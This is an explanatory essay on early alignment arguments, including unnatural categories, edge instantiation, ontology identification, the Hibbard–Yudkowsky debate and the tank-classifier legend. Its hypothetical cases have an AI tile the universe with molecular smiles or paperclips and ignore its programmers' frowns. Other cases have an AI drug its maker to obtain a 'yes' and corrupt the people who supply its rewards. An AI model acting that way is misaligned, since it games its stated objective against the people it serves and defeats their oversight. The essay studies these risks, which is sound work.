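# Unnatural categories, edge instantiation and ontology identification: early claims that AI would carve human values differently

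## The claim and the ideas it rests on

A program trained on labelled photographs can learn to recognise smiles in new photographs about as well as a person does. If it is then given a molecule-sized model of a smiling face, which nobody thought to include in the training photographs, it may well classify the model as a smile because the shape is right. A person who wanted more smiles in the world would know at once that this wasn't what they meant.

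Between 2001 and 2019, several writers on the risks of advanced AI drew a general lesson from cases of this kind. The lesson, which can be called the partial-comprehension claim, was that an AI's learned concept of something people value would match the human concept in familiar cases but fail in cases unlike the ones it learned from.

The claim took three forms, all of which rest on a few ideas from decision theory and machine learning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used "unnatural category" to mean a category whose boundary depends sensitively on the values of whoever draws it. Edge instantiation is the tendency of the highest-scoring solution to be an extreme case that people would not count as what they asked for. Ontology identification is the problem of keeping a goal attached to the same things in the world when the AI changes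 how it represents the world.

### Utility functions, world models and objectives

A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better. A maximiser is an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected number. To find that number for an action a, the agent takes each outcome o that might follow, multiplies its utility U(o) by its probability given the action, and adds up the results:

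EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

If U counts smiles, an action certain to produce ten smiles scores 10. An action with a one-in-five chance of producing a hundred smiles, and otherwise none, scores 20, so the maximiser chooses the second. Whether the smiles are sincere doesn't affect its choice, because U has no term for sincerity.

The probabilities in the formula come from the agent's world model, the part of it that represents and predicts how things are. U is the agent's objective, the standard by which it ranks outcomes. In a car's navigation system, the map is the world model, and the driver sets the objective by choosing the fastest or the cheapest route. Correcting the map may change the route, but if the driver chose the fastest route, the system will still search for the fastest one.

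*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares 2015), a technical report for MIRI, similarly described an advanced AI. The system builds a causal model of its surroundings from data, predicts the outcome of each available action, rates those outcomes by some method, and takes the action with the best-rated outcome. More data will automatically improve the model, but it will improve the ratings only if the designers have built a way for data to change them.

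This picture rests on an assumption that the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so the thesis leaves open whether some goals are irrational in a richer sense. It also concerns only which minds are possible. Bostrom noted that how hard it would be to give a powerful system a goal that respects human beings is a separate question.

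### Learning from labelled examples

In supervised learning, people label examples ("smile" or "not a smile") without specifying why each label applies. A program adjusts itself until its answers match the labels, then applies whatever rule it has arrived at to new cases.

This leaves a great deal open, even in a very small case. A strip of three black-or-white pixels can form eight pictures. If someone labels five of them, a rule can classify each of the remaining three either way, so eight different rules fit the labels perfectly and disagree about the rest. Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) makes the same calculation for black-and-white pictures 256 pixels on a side. There are 2 to the power of 65,536 such pictures, and the number of rules for sorting them is 2 to the power of that number. No collection of photographs that anyone could assemble would come close to singling out one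 rule.

Programs still settle on a rule. Whatever leads a learner to one rule over others that fit the same examples is called its inductive bias. A preference for simple rules is an inductive bias, and so is a tendency to rely on brightness more than on shape. Yudkowsky called supervised learning "almost entirely a matter of inductive bias". People have such biases too, and the worry is that a program's may differ from its teacher's in ways that the examples never reveal.

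They appear under distribution shift, when the cases a system handles differ from those it was trained on. The usual example is a story about the US Army, which Yudkowsky retold with a warning that it may not be true. Researchers had 200 photographs, half of camouflaged tanks among trees and half of trees alone. They trained a neural network on 100 of these, and it sorted the other 100 without a mistake. When the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers' photographs of tanks had all been taken on cloudy days and those of empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

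Holding back half the photographs for a test was sound practice, but it did not expose the fault because the test photographs had the same fault as the training photographs. Good results on held-back examples give a statistical guarantee only for new cases from the same source, and a molecule-sized face does not come from the same source as a set of portraits. A capable agent can also create this mismatch itself by making things that did not exist when people chose the examples.

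### Three claims that people run together

Discussions of this subject often mix up the partial-comprehension claim with two others.

One claim is that an advanced AI will not understand what people value. This is the easiest claim to test and the one these writers most firmly deny making. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* because readers were citing it as proof that he had once expected superintelligent machines to be bad at predicting human values. He wrote that the essay is about how much information it takes to specify human values, and therefore how much would have to be put into what an AI wants, not about what the AI could predict. Barnett, a critic of MIRI's record, agrees with him on this point. He opened *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) by asking readers not to take him as saying that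 MIRI thought AIs would fail to understand human values.

Another idea is the genie argument, that an AI could understand what its makers meant and still pursue only the objective it was given. Soares compared this to people, who have worked out that natural selection "intended" sexual pleasure to serve reproduction but do not adopt that purpose or conclude that contraception is abhorrent.

An imaginary exam on what people value helps distinguish the claims. An AI that fails the everyday questions does not understand us. The partial-comprehension claim predicts that an AI will pass those but get strange questions wrong. Even a perfect score would not refute the genie argument, because the exam tests what an AI knows, not what it will pursue.

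One system could fit more than one of these descriptions. Its designers might install an early, faulty concept of smiling as its objective, and its world model might later include a much better concept that has no influence on what it does. Soares kept the issues separate within a single report. He makes the point about contraception in the introduction and discusses gaps in the training examples and changes in the world model in separate sections.

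### Chronology

The argument began with a proposal by Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a short magazine column, Hibbard (2001) rejected fixed laws for robots because laws are always ambiguous, and imagined a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes. He wanted machines to learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result as the basic values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might tile the galaxy with tiny molecular smiling faces, and their dispute supplied the standard example.

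In a 2007 essay on wishes, Yudkowsky imagined a device that brings about whatever outcome its owner specifies. He concluded that no wish is safe unless it contains the whole of human morality. In August 2008 he published *Magical Categories*, a reply to Hibbard that applies the idea of an unnatural category to machine learning.

In May 2011 Peter de Blanc, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later renamed MIRI), described a different problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent's designers may define its goal in terms of one model of the world, and the agent may then replace that model with a better one in which those terms no longer appear. De Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis, and Soares later credited him with introducing the ontology identification problem.

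Rob Bensinger published the best-known statement of the genie argument, *The genie knows but doesn't care*, in September 2013. A year later, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the term "perverse instantiation" to a much wider audience. The term covers cases in which an AI satisfies the letter of its goal in a way its makers neither foresaw nor wanted. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) repeats one of Bostrom's examples, in which a machine with the goal of making people smile paralyses their facial muscles. The term spans more than one of the claims above. *Superintelligence 12* (Grace 2014), a summary for a reading group on the book, mostly discusses odd ways of scoring well, but it also includes the genie argument. Grace raises the natural objection that so clever a machine would know what we meant, and replies that it would know, but its goal is smiles.

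From about 2015 to 2017, Yudkowsky and others wrote up these problems on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles. Arbital's *Value identification problem* lists both edge instantiation and ontology identification. Value identification, also called value specification, is the problem of specifying a function that separates valuable outcomes from others well enough for an AI to act on it.

### The AI these writers expected, and language models

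Most of this work assumes a designed agent with an explicit utility function. De Blanc started with goals expressed as utility functions over the states of the agent's model, and considered a programmer who assigns the utilities "by hand". In Bensinger's essay, a programmer writes the utility function of a "seed" AI, which then rewrites itself into a superintelligence while keeping its original values. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) pointed out that programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so a programmer would have to define it, ultimately, in terms of mathematical operators and memory addresses. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, concerned the same kind of system, with headings such as "Highly Reliable Agent Designs" and "Value Specification".

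Some of these writers expected AI to learn human values rather than have programmers write them out line by line. Hibbard wanted learning machines from the start. Bostrom thought that writing out a complete set of human goals in code was "hopelessly out of reach" (quoted in Petersen) and looked for ways an AI could learn them. A second MIRI agenda, by Taylor and colleagues (2016), dealt with machine learning, and its topics included imitating human behaviour. The typical design kept the objective separate from the world model, and engineers would supply the objective either by writing a function or by training one.

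Nobody writes a utility function for a large language model, and nobody can point to a place inside it where its goals are stored. Developers first train a neural network to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge amount of text. They then train it further, partly on examples of good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, which makes the network more likely to produce answers that score highly. The same training produces both the model's knowledge of people and its readiness to help or refuse them, and both are stored in the same billions of numerical weights. The model may behave as if it had aims, but researchers have to infer them from its behaviour or from difficult study of its internal workings.

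The training examples also differ: Hibbard's recogniser would have learned from faces, voices and gestures, whereas a language model learns from what people have written about happiness, fraud, brain death and wish-granting genies. That writing includes many arguments over borderline cases, very possibly the one about molecular smiles. People can also describe a strange case to the model in ordinary words and ask how it would classify the case before anything depends on the answer.

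One part of the training process still uses the older design. The scores used in reinforcement learning often come from a reward model, a second network that developers train on people's judgements of which answers are better. The reward model is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want, and training pushes the language model towards whatever the proxy scores highly. This is close to what Hibbard proposed in 2001, except that the network judges answers instead of faces.

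## Unnatural categories: concepts whose boundaries depend on values

A network that learns from people's judgements, whether of faces or of answers, has to work out where people draw a line. In August 2008 Yudkowsky argued that some lines are much harder to work out than others, because people draw them according to what they care about. These are the categories he called unnatural. (Zack Davis later used "unnatural category" in a different sense, for a category that someone draws in an awkward place in order to mislead others.)

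### From poisons to paperclips

Yudkowsky's first example was poison. Hemlock, cyanide and viper venom are poisons, while carrots and water are not, but nobody could tell this by looking at them. One would have to give them to people and see who died. The test needs some care, since a ton of carrots can crush a person and drinking too much water can be fatal. He proposed, as a first approximation, that a substance is a fatal poison if and only if giving it to a person causes them to enter a state that counts as dead.

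This rule classifies substances by their effects on something else. A chemist who knew nothing about humans would have no reason to group cyanide with hemlock, and one who cared only about dogs would add chocolate to the group. Still, anyone who can tell the living from the dead can test a substance against the rule, so any remaining difficulty is in deciding what counts as dead.

Suppose one poison withers a kidney, and another kills nearly all the neurons in the brain but leaves enough of the brainstem for the body to keep breathing. Most people would call the brain poison fatal and the kidney poison merely dangerous, although both destroy an organ and leave the body breathing. Yudkowsky's explanation was that people care far more about their brains than about a kidney, so they sort poisons in the way that would help them most if they had to choose one.

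He then changed the example so that the poison turns most of a woman's cerebral cortex to fluid but does not destroy her brain completely. He named her after Terri Schiavo, a Florida woman whose husband and parents spent years in court over whether doctors should remove her feeding tube. She died in 2005, after doctors removed it. Doctors could scan what is left of the woman's brain and test what she is still able to do, but they could not tell from the results whether the poison had killed her or only injured her unless people had already agreed which abilities she needs to count as a living person.

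Happiness raises the same difficulty. If electrodes permanently stimulate the pleasure centre of someone's brain, the result may closely resemble happiness. Yudkowsky thought people who ask whether it is "true happiness" are really asking whether it is happiness worth having. Those who find it worthless will say it isn't true happiness, however strong the resemblance. He therefore considered values themselves the most unnatural categories.

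His last case was the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make more paperclips. In this version, its makers also love paperclips for their own sake. They show the AI many paperclips and near misses, such as staples and glue sticks, and find that it sorts new objects just as they do. They make this learned concept its objective. Once the AI is powerful, it considers a paperclip shape the size of a molecule, which nobody had shown it. Its makers would have agonised over this and finally decided it wasn't a real paperclip. But they never thought of it, so their examples included nothing with the right shape and the wrong size. The AI fills the universe with molecular paperclips, much as Hibbard's machine might have filled it with molecular smiles.

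### The argument in four premises

These cases add up to an argument with four premises:

1. People draw some boundaries in order to predict. "Bird" is a useful category because an animal with feathers and a beak will probably lay eggs.
2. People draw other boundaries in order to choose, and group together things that are about equally good or bad.
3. No experiment can show where a boundary of choice belongs unless people have already decided which facts matter.
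4. Most of the things people value for their own sake have boundaries of choice.

If all four are true, an AI could know every physical fact about an object and still not know whether people would put it in the category.

Yudkowsky and others later restated the idea on Arbital, mostly under the name "value-laden". *Value-laden* applies the term to any category that an agent could not reliably work out without a lot of complicated information about human goals and desires. For example, if an agent is asked to cure cancer without important side effects, its cure might change the level of a thyroid hormone, and whether this matters depends on what people consider important. In *Humean degree of freedom*, Yudkowsky makes the same point about asking an AI to report the "important impacts" of an action. The title refers to David Hume, who distinguished claims about what is from claims about what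 ought to be.

Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* adds a contrast with physics. If the boundary of a concept depends on general relativity, a clever enough AI will discover general relativity and then see a simple definition of the concept. There may be no simple definition to find when the boundary depends on human values, even for an AI that knows a lot about its environment. Arbital calls such concepts "less natural for AIs to learn".

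Prediction and choice are less cleanly divided than the example of the kidney and brain poisons suggests. Someone who has lost a kidney will probably wake up and talk, while someone who has lost nearly all of their brain will not. A neurologist who cared nothing for either patient would still put them in different groups, because the difference predicts almost everything they will do next. An AI would probably find this boundary for the same reason. Prediction is much less useful for deciding exactly where the boundary falls among cases of partial brain damage, the kind of case Schiavo's family disagreed about.

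A commenter called torekp made a related objection when MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Unnatural Categories* reposted the essay for discussion. Torekp thought that naturalness was a matter of degree, although Yudkowsky's terms suggested that categories were either natural or unnatural. Torekp also pointed out that a mind can build a category out of an agent and its utility function without sharing the agent's values. For example, a vegetarian who has worked in a steakhouse can predict which steaks the customers will send back. So a mind may be unable to form a category from chemistry and anatomy alone, yet form it easily once it also understands people.

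This fits the later definition in *Value-laden*, which concerns how much an agent needs to know and leaves open whether the agent could learn it. It also shows that the contrast with general relativity is ambiguous. People and their opinions are part of an AI's environment, so an AI that learned enough about its environment would learn about them too. When the task is to predict what people would call an important side effect, this knowledge is no different from other knowledge about the environment.

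Yudkowsky expected the reply that the AI could simply ask. His essay ends with a reader who proposes that the AI should show things to its maker and count whatever gets a "yes" as a paperclip. Yudkowsky answered only with a hint to look again at the words "ask", "me" and "say 'Yes'". Each has boundary cases of its own. For example, if the AI drugs its maker and then shows him a molecular paperclip, it is unclear whether it has asked him. This is a good reason not to make "yes" the thing the AI pursues, but a weaker objection to asking as a way of gathering information, where the AI gains nothing from one answer over another. The molecular paperclip would have caused no trouble if anyone had raised it before the makers fixed the objective, but either the makers or the AI would have had to think of it.

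Yudkowsky claimed that most human values turn out to be unnatural categories "sooner or later". He argued from examples and offered no count. The qualification matters because two people can use a word for a lifetime without discovering that they mean slightly different things by it, if nothing they meet falls between the two meanings. For most of history, a person's heart, lungs and brain stopped working within minutes of one another, so people with quite different ideas of death would have agreed about nearly every corpse. Modern medicine made it possible for these organs to stop at very different times. People are more likely to discover such differences if a powerful agent starts making new things to fit the word.

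### Is "paperclip" a natural category?

An office worker who isn't sure whether an odd object is a paperclip can usually find out by trying to hold papers together with it. A molecular paperclip fails this test. The test works because she wants paperclips for a purpose. The makers in Yudkowsky's example want paperclips for their own sake, so they have no further purpose to test an object against.

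An AI that values paperclips can decide whether a molecular paperclip counts as one, because its utility function assigns a number to it. The difficulty is for the AI's makers, who wanted it to use their own boundary but gave it examples that fitted several. Whether a category is unnatural therefore depends partly on why someone wants it, and unnaturalness matters most when one mind has to pass the category on to another.

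If any category becomes unnatural as soon as someone values it for its own sake, then the claim that most human values are unnatural categories is true almost by definition, so it doesn't show how hard human values in particular would be to teach. Some valued categories would be easy to teach. A maker who loved everything shaped like a paperclip, at any size, could explain this in one sentence. Teaching an AI about happiness or death would be harder only if it takes much more information to describe where humans draw the boundary. Yudkowsky believed that it does, and had argued for this in his 2007 essay on wishes, but the paperclip case doesn't establish it.

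### What counts as a mistake when people disagree

Schiavo's husband and her parents looked at the same woman and disagreed, which is good evidence that the boundary of "alive" depends on values. But her case is a poor example of something an AI could get wrong, because whatever the AI said about her, many thoughtful people would have agreed and many others would have been appalled.

Yudkowsky's standard in the paperclip case was what the makers would have decided if they had thought hard about it. This works if hard thought leads to one answer. But he also believed that moral argument can redraw the boundary of a value and so change a person's utility function. If so, the answer may depend on which arguments the person hears.

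Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gave temperature as an example of a concept that can be extended in more than one way in AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). People once had a single idea of temperature, roughly how hot or cold the day felt. Physicists now define it as the derivative of energy with respect to entropy, while neuroscientists study how people feel heat. Both concepts descend from the original idea, and neither is a mistake about it. Armstrong thought there is sometimes one clear way to extend a concept, sometimes several, and sometimes a mixture. He added that physics may give the wrong impression because it tends to offer a single definite answer, perhaps only because people discarded the others along the way.

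A more radical worry, which comes from experimental work on moral judgement, is that people may not have clear moral concepts at all, only "motley" dispositions to make judgements that don't fit together. Tsu (2012) mentions this possibility in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, but replies that the experiments are open to other interpretations. If the worry is right, there may be no definite boundaries for an AI's concept to match.

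An AI's concept is clearly wrong only when it departs from an answer that nearly everyone would give. Nearly everyone would reject a universe full of molecular paperclips or molecular smiles. The electrodes are more doubtful, since a person who thinks that pleasure is the only good might accept them. To support the partial-comprehension claim, a case must be strange enough that nobody included it in the training examples, yet clear enough that people agree about it once it comes up. Many famous moral dilemmas are unsuitable because people disagree about them.

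In a case like Schiavo's, an AI could still make a different error by acting irreversibly on a question that people had not settled. Yudkowsky mentioned one cautious policy of treating a being whose personhood is uncertain as a person. To follow it, an AI would only have to recognise that the question was unsettled.

### Are evaluative concepts "shapeless"?

Philosophers had been arguing about a similar idea since 1981, without AI in mind. Much of the debate concerns thick concepts, which are more specific than "good" or "wrong". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives kind, courageous, selfish and cruel as examples. Calling an act cruel seems both to describe and to condemn it. John McDowell asked whether the description could be separated from the condemnation. Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations*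 that McDowell's opponents thought it could, so that someone might learn which acts are cruel without taking part in the evaluation.

McDowell and his opponents both accepted supervenience, the claim that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. McDowell argued that, even so, there may be no neutral description that picks out all the cruel acts and nothing else. However long a list of cruel acts one makes in neutral terms, someone might have to understand cruelty already to see why those acts belong together and to extend the list to new cases. Other philosophers later called this the thesis that evaluative concepts are "shapeless".

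In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen quotes two examples. Margaret Little observed that kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, while a doctor who causes pain during a spinal tap is not. Simon Kirchin imagined that it might be cruel to refuse chocolate to a small child who badly wants it, but kind if the aim is to protect her teeth. If someone has just hurt her feelings, it might be kinder to share it. The list of details that could change the verdict seems endless. In *Shapelessness and the Thick*, Roberts (2011) argues that anyone who thinks thick concepts cannot be reduced to simpler parts has to accept that they are shapeless.

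If McDowell is right, an AI that learned "cruel" from neutral features of labelled cases might match every label and still have no basis for judging a new one. This conclusion would be stronger than Yudkowsky's, because it would apply to ordinary new cases as well as strange ones.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith thought this could not be right. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) begins with someone whose verdict on an act changes as she learns more descriptive information about it. She judges the act wrong when she hears that it broke a promise, right when she learns that it saved a life, and wrong again when she learns that many more people died as a result.

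Their main argument, as Tsu reports it, is that people encounter only a limited number of wrong acts while learning the word "wrong", but can then apply it to acts they have never encountered. According to Jackson and his colleagues, the best explanation is that wrong acts have something in common, even if it is enormously complex, and that people have learned to recognize it. If right acts had nothing natural in common, people would be responding to "a mess", and it would be incredible that they used the word so consistently.

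The shared feature can be messy. Wittgenstein had argued that games have nothing in common beyond being games, only overlapping resemblances. One game might share feature F1 with a second, which shares F2 with a third, which shares F3 with a fourth. Jackson and his colleagues replied that all four then have the property of being F1 or F2 or F3. That pattern is clumsy, but a learner could still pick it up.

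Tsu collects several replies:

- Jay Garfield argued that a pattern would have to be short and clear for people to learn it, yet nobody has produced a convincing one even for "game".
- Eleanor Rosch found that people take longer to identify penguins as birds than robins. This suggests that they learn the features of typical birds, and that there may be nothing common to all birds that they have latched onto.
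- McDowell held that competent speakers share a "form of life", a sense of what is funny, outrageous or similar to what. Tsu's example is a grown man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his elderly parents. A Chinese observer may see filial piety. An outsider could watch several such performances, notice everything they have in common, and still not see why they count as pious.

Garfield's reply is the weakest of these, since people can follow rules that they cannot state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a speaker who just "sees" that a sentence is ungrammatical, even if rules govern grammar. Rosch's more interesting result suggests that people are quicker and surer with typical cases than with odd ones, so an AI that showed the same pattern would not be unusual in that respect.

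Tsu also questions what "in common" means. People use the word "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemistry. Whether the two are alike depends on the measure of similarity, and Jackson and his colleagues never supply one. A machine learner also needs such a measure, and its inductive bias partly serves as one.

Väyrynen separates a weak form of shapelessness from a strong one. On the weak form, the *meaning* of "cruel" contains no neutral description of cruel acts, but someone who knew which acts were cruel might still discover a neutral pattern in them. On the strong form, no such pattern exists. Only the strong form would defeat a learner that looked for patterns in neutral data. Väyrynen found no direct argument for it in the literature and left open whether it is true.

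He also argues that shapelessness, if it exists, is not unique to values. Nobody has defined "horse" or "red" in independent terms either. "Painful" and some biological terms for bodily structures seem to resist definition in the same way. Such structures can develop normally even when a gene usually involved is missing. This weakens the case for expecting AI to have particular trouble with evaluative concepts. Programs learn to recognise horses in photographs without being given a definition, so the lack of a definition cannot by itself stop a program from learning "cruel".

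Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument, however, gives an AI's designers little reassurance. If it works, it shows that creatures like us can find a pattern in a limited number of cases, but it doesn't show that a learner with different biases would find the same one. They also infer the pattern from people's ability to apply moral words consistently to new cases, and that ability may not extend to every new case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions philosophers who regard moral wisdom as a wide-ranging skill that can still fail in utterly novel circumstances. In a case like Schiavo's, where competent speakers gave opposite answers, consistent use offers little evidence of a shared pattern for an AI to learn.

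## Learning a value-laden concept from examples

Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued for several years about whether a machine could learn what happiness is from examples. Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* came out of that argument, but the essay quotes only a few lines from Hibbard, and his position was more careful than they suggest.

### Happy faces and tiny mannequins

In the plan he published in 2001, Hibbard wanted machines to be rewarded for smiles, but also to predict people's future happiness and treat the predictions as values, along with measures of health and wealth. He warned against reducing these values to a single number such as average happiness, because that might reward a machine for causing the deaths of unhappy people. He wanted machines to follow the example of a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where it will help.

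In May 2003, on the SL4 mailing list, Yudkowsky objected that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy an AI trained to value happy faces, voices and body language. Such training would seem to work until the AI was strong enough to replace people with mannequins. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied that Yudkowsky was describing a reflex, and that an intelligent mind uses a model of the world to predict the long-term effects of its behaviour. He gave the example of a baby, who at first loves its mother for warmth, milk and smiles, and connects these simple values to a rich understanding of her as its mind develops. Hibbard added that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice, but had never thought of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

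He expected the same development in "any truly intelligent AI". But his examples are all human, and babies may be born with traits that help them progress from valuing milk to valuing love. A machine that started from the same rewards might build an equally rich model of its makers but attach its values to a different part of that model.

### The emails of 2006

The argument resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter on AI risk for a book that Bostrom was editing. He quoted Hibbard's plan, told the story of the tanks, and asked whether a superintelligence built according to the plan would tile the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

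Hibbard (2006), in an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, complained that he had never proposed to use a network like the Army's. He also argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could build a recogniser of faces and voices that was more accurate than a person and would "certainly not be fooled" by molecular pictures. Finally, he said he had changed his plan in 2004 so that the machine's idea of happiness would no longer be fixed. In the new version, one set of learning processes keeps learning to recognise people and their happiness, and is rewarded when people agree with it. A second set learns how to act, and is rewarded for whatever the first set recognises as happiness.

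Yudkowsky (2006) replied the next day that the quality of the implementation didn't matter. He argued that a network the size of a galaxy, trained on the same photographs of tanks, could have learned the same wrong rule. The rule looks foolish only to people who know what the programmers wanted. Continuing to correct the AI wouldn't help either, because a young AI cannot make molecular smiles, so nobody teaches it that they don't count. Once it can make them, its programmers' frowns will matter very little compared with the vast number of tiny smiles.

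Hibbard (2006) then asked Yudkowsky to say which failure he was predicting. He argued that the machine would be no threat if learning from rewards could not produce intelligence, and that if it could, a machine able to rule the galaxy should also be able to recognise a human being. He listed six conditions for a fairer test case. One was that the machine would recognise emotions as accurately as any person and keep relearning how to do so. Another was that it would score a dead person as maximally unhappy, so that it could never gain by killing unhappy people. In a public rebuttal, *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard called Yudkowsky's assumptions contradictory and accused him of preferring drama to reason.

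Yudkowsky (2006) thought that this confused discriminating between two things with classifying them. He agreed that a superintelligence could discriminate between a molecular smile and a human one. But classifying them means deciding whether they belong in the same category, and a system can't work out from intelligence alone which category its makers had in mind. He later gave the example of someone sorting artworks, who might say that the *Mona Lisa* is obviously smiling while understanding that she is only paint.

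Hibbard accepted the distinction and gave his fullest answer on 15 June (Hibbard, 2006). He wrote that people widely agree about how to classify things, which is how they know what others mean. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind will learn to classify as people do if it is rewarded for agreeing with them. He acknowledged that it won't match everyone in unclear cases, but said that almost everyone agrees about what counts as human and that a molecular smiley face does not.

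This answers the point about classifying, but a machine can be rewarded for agreement only on cases that somebody has judged. For all the others, Hibbard relied on an analogy with people, who learn by reinforcement and end up agreeing about new cases. He concluded that a superintelligence that learned by reinforcement would agree with them too. That follows if people agree because they are intelligent, but not if they agree because they have similar brains and upbringings.

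Others on the list raised similar objections. Robin Lee Powell suggested that Hibbard's machine would switch on everyone's pleasure centres and leave them on. Hibbard (2006) replied that the machine should aim at long-term satisfaction with life, which people recognise in those who have love, meaningful work and good conversation, but not in someone with an electrode in their head. He considered what people say an important part of how they express happiness.

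In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky later added that getting the boundary of "smile" exactly right would not fix the plan. A superintelligence with a perfect concept of a human smile could still wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start copying them, because its makers had given it the wrong goal. He thought the 2004 version would end in much the same way, with an AI mass-producing things that resembled programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms.

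Yudkowsky called a word like "good" a magical category when a designer expects it to specify everything the AI needs. He thought designers do this for two reasons. They underestimate how complex their own concepts are, because they use most of that complexity without noticing it. They also assume that a clever machine will see any classification other than theirs as a mistake, because they would hate the results themselves.

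Hibbard never accepted this. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012), an exchange with Muehlhauser, the director of Yudkowsky's institute, he maintained that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity is intelligent enough to learn human values. He worried more about an AI that learned the values of a rich and powerful few. Muehlhauser replied that being able to learn human values is different from being motivated to learn them. Hibbard did come to take one related danger seriously. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) discusses machines that corrupt the source of their own rewards, for instance by altering the people whose values they serve. He proposed that the machine judge outcomes at one time by the values people hold at another, so that it would gain nothing by changing people.

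### Where the tank story came from

Hibbard's first complaint, about the tank story, had more merit than either man knew. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected dozens of tellings and concluded that the story probably never happened. The versions disagree about almost everything, including whether the tanks were American, Soviet or plywood, and whether the network detected clouds, shadows, the time of day or an accident in developing the film. None can be traced to a report by anyone who did the work. Kaufman, in *Detecting Tanks*, had also come to doubt the story, partly because nobody has come forward to set the record straight even though it is so widely known.

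In 1962 and 1963 Laveen Kanal and his colleagues at Philco-Ford did build a layered network to find tanks in aerial photographs. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled hearing a talk on such a network in Los Angeles at about that time. Afterwards he said that the picture with tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim. Fredkin didn't say that anyone confirmed this. Gwern suspects that the talk was about Kanal's project, and that people repeated Fredkin's question until they took it for a finding. If so, Fredkin was probably wrong about the network, because the team processed its photographs in a way that removed overall brightness. The Army classified the final reports and the promised money went to another group, so no later paper corrected the rumour.

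The earliest printed version that Gwern found was published in 1992 by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart. They used the story to argue that a network will share people's sense of how to generalise only if it shares the brain's size, architecture, initial connections and socialisation. Their argument casts doubt on Hibbard's analogy between people and machines, whether or not the story is true.

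Researchers have since documented real cases of the same fault. Gwern cites a 2019 study in which an older kind of image classifier recognised horses partly by a copyright watermark on the photographs. A neural network in the same study recognised horses from the correct parts of the picture, though it may have been identifying aeroplanes by the sky behind them. In a 2011 study, the accuracy of a classifier trained to recognise cars on one collection of images fell from 57% to 36% on a second collection, a large drop, though the classifier had clearly learned something about cars.

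The tank story, even if true, would be an imperfect guide to molecular smiles. The Army's network fails on ordinary photographs of tanks, so testing it on new photographs taken in mixed weather would reveal the fault. But a concept of smiling that includes molecular smiles could pass every test that uses pictures of real people.

### Counting the concepts

Yudkowsky's general argument rests on counting possible concepts, so it doesn't depend on the tank example. If n yes-or-no attributes are enough to describe any object, there are 2^n possible objects. A concept either includes or excludes each object, so there are 2^(2^n) possible concepts.

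Three attributes give 8 objects and 256 concepts. In the table below, the attributes are having a smiling shape, being the size of a face, and being alive or part of something alive. A teacher has labelled five of the eight objects.

| Smiling shape | Face-sized | Living | Example | Teacher's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A person's smile | Smile |
| No | Yes | Yes | A frown | Not a smile |
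| No | Yes | No | A dinner plate | Not a smile |
| No | No | Yes | A bacterium | Not a smile |
| No | No | No | A grain of dust | Not a smile |
| Yes | Yes | No | A smiling mask | – |
| Yes | No | Yes | A smile-shaped microbe | – |
| Yes | No | No | A molecular smile | – |

As with the strip of three pixels, five labels leave 8 concepts, because each label rules out half of those that were left. Half of these 8 classify the molecular smile as a smile. In general, k labels leave 2^(2^n − k) concepts, and half of them include any given unlabelled object. The count therefore gives no reason to expect either answer, and the outcome depends on the learner's inductive bias.

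Suppose the learner prefers short rules. The only single-attribute rule that fits the five labels is "anything with a smiling shape", which includes the molecular smile. If the teacher labels the mask "not a smile", that rule no longer fits, and the shortest one that does is "anything living with a smiling shape". This rule excludes the molecular smile, even though nobody has labelled or thought of one. So a sensible bias can lead to the wrong concept, and one well-chosen example can sometimes correct it.

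Real data has far more attributes. For Yudkowsky's black-and-white pictures, n is 65,536, and a learner with no bias would need a label for every possible picture before it could settle on a concept. Looking more closely at a picture doesn't help either, because it has no 65,537th bit that marks it as a "yes".

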